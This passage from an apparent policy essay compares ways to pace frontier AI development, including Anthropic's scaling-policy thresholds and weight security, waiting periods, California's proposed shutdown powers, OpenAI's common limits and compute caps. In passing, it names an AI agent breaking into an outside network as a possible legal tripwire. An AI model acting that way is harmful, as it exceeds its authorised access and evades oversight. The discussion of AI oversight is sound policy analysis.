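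Old written commitments are better evidence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defined its top threshold for AI research as two years of progress in one year, and the threshold that replaced it uses the same definition. Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require protecting model weights against state-backed thieves once this threshold was crossed. Anthropic declared a refined version of the threshold met in November 2026. In June, it had judged that a highly capable state attacker might well get at its models' unprotected biology capabilities. Unless security had improved enormously by November, Anthropic would have had to either pause or invoke the old policy's escape clause.

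Under the new policy, Anthropic chose its response afterwards. The six-week training delay, announced 20 days after the declaration, also served partly to secure the weights. But no outsider could have predicted the delay's length from the policy. Anthropic calls the delay and its other new measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Comparing the remedies

A commitment can reverse the default by requiring safeguards unless safety is shown, which works well for filters. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this would work for decisions to halt development. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to approve. Companies could then carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The rule could also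 discourage a company from running the risky tests that reveal bad behaviour. And because it applies to each deployment, it does not address the theft of research ideas from a company that has not deployed anything dangerous.

Westover's objection is strongest when an auditor must answer yes or no without a standard to apply. It is weaker if unclear evidence automatically counts as a no, but then the rule amounts to a halt of unknown length. Westover also accepts that such a rule might pause development for too long.

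*Advance notice of changes.* California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Requiring notice before the change would do more. Anthropic was still using the old definition of CB-2 on 7 April. With a 90-day notice period, new wording could not have taken effect before 6 July, so the company would have had to judge Mythos 5, released in June, by the old definition. A notice period would also delay corrections of real mistakes. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in 134 days, and some changes to a policy revised that often are probably urgent. Companies could exempt changes that only tighten a rule.

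Outside reviewers help with the incentive problem because they do not bear the burden of the response. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. But a reviewer without power over the decision can only embarrass the company. For example, nobody was required to act on METR's estimate of 1.97 for the pace of Anthropic's research.

Government power to act is the only remedy that binds a company that disagrees, and the only one that can bind its rivals at the same time. It therefore answers the complaint that one company can't stop while its rivals continue. The evidence would still be hard to interpret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects contested judgement calls under any procedure, but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

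Liability can support all of these. In the table of costs at the start, raising the company's own loss from $20 billion to $50 billion lowered the probability at which it would pause from 50 to 20 percent. Amodei's plan would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they complied with AI safety law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own. A company can lose no more than it owns, which is far less than the damage from a pandemic.

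### The proposals of late 2026

By November, calls to "pace" AI development had become common, but Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Several proposals have since become more specific.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use through a defined administrative process if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The plan would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

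On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for AI and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

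OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared checks that companies would adopt individually. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes them as "common limits" based on pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that pretraining loss does not capture what a model learns after pretraining.

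In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. The cap would not depend on a danger threshold. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an auditor would check the figures.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Response | Can outsiders measure the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
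| Amodei, blocking power | "Unacceptable risk", or capability that outruns safety and security | Government | Block release, training or internal use | Not until someone sets the levels |
| Amodei, waiting period | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | An agency can extend the wait | 60 to 90 days without use in capability research | The days, but not "significantly" |
| Anthropic's experiment | A model that "advances the frontier" | Anthropic | The same, for 14 days | The days, but Anthropic judges which models count |
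| California, shutdown | An emergency involving a dangerous model | The state | Immediate shutdown | No |
| California, cap on self-improvement | Left to those who would use the power | The state | Limits on development and use | No |
| OpenAI | Loss and other measurements reach a common limit | Each company | Stop at the limit until monitoring catches up | Loss, if companies publish it; the monitoring milestone is harder |
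| Larsen and Dean | None, since the cap always applies | An auditor verifies | At most 15% of computing power for capability research | Yes, through the audit |

The proposals with the most forceful responses have the vaguest triggers. This is partly deliberate, because an official facing a new kind of emergency needs discretion. But a company has less reason to prepare for a power when it can't tell what would trigger it, and the company can challenge each use of the power as arbitrary. A legislature could name a few measurable events, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside network, that require the agency to decide within days whether to act, while letting it act on other evidence as well.

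The waiting period is the easiest response to turn into a proper tripwire, because it starts on a date that staff can record and needs no proof of danger. Lifland's group, which favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by two and four weeks, and the six-week training delay by only two or three days, since research continues meanwhile. These estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but the ranking is plausible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. If there are six more generations of models before the most dangerous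 level, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total 84 days.

Those longer estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement, but the word "significantly" exempts small ones. A developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of models to its researchers, each only slightly better than the last. Extended Benefits has a similar weakness, since its baseline rises along with unemployment. The law could close the loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, using a capability index that an outside body calculates.

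It is also unsettled whether the federal government or the states would hold these powers. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let federal law override state law on the specific safety functions it covered. Amodei now says federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress chose the earlier approach, it could cancel California's shutdown power before anyone had used it.
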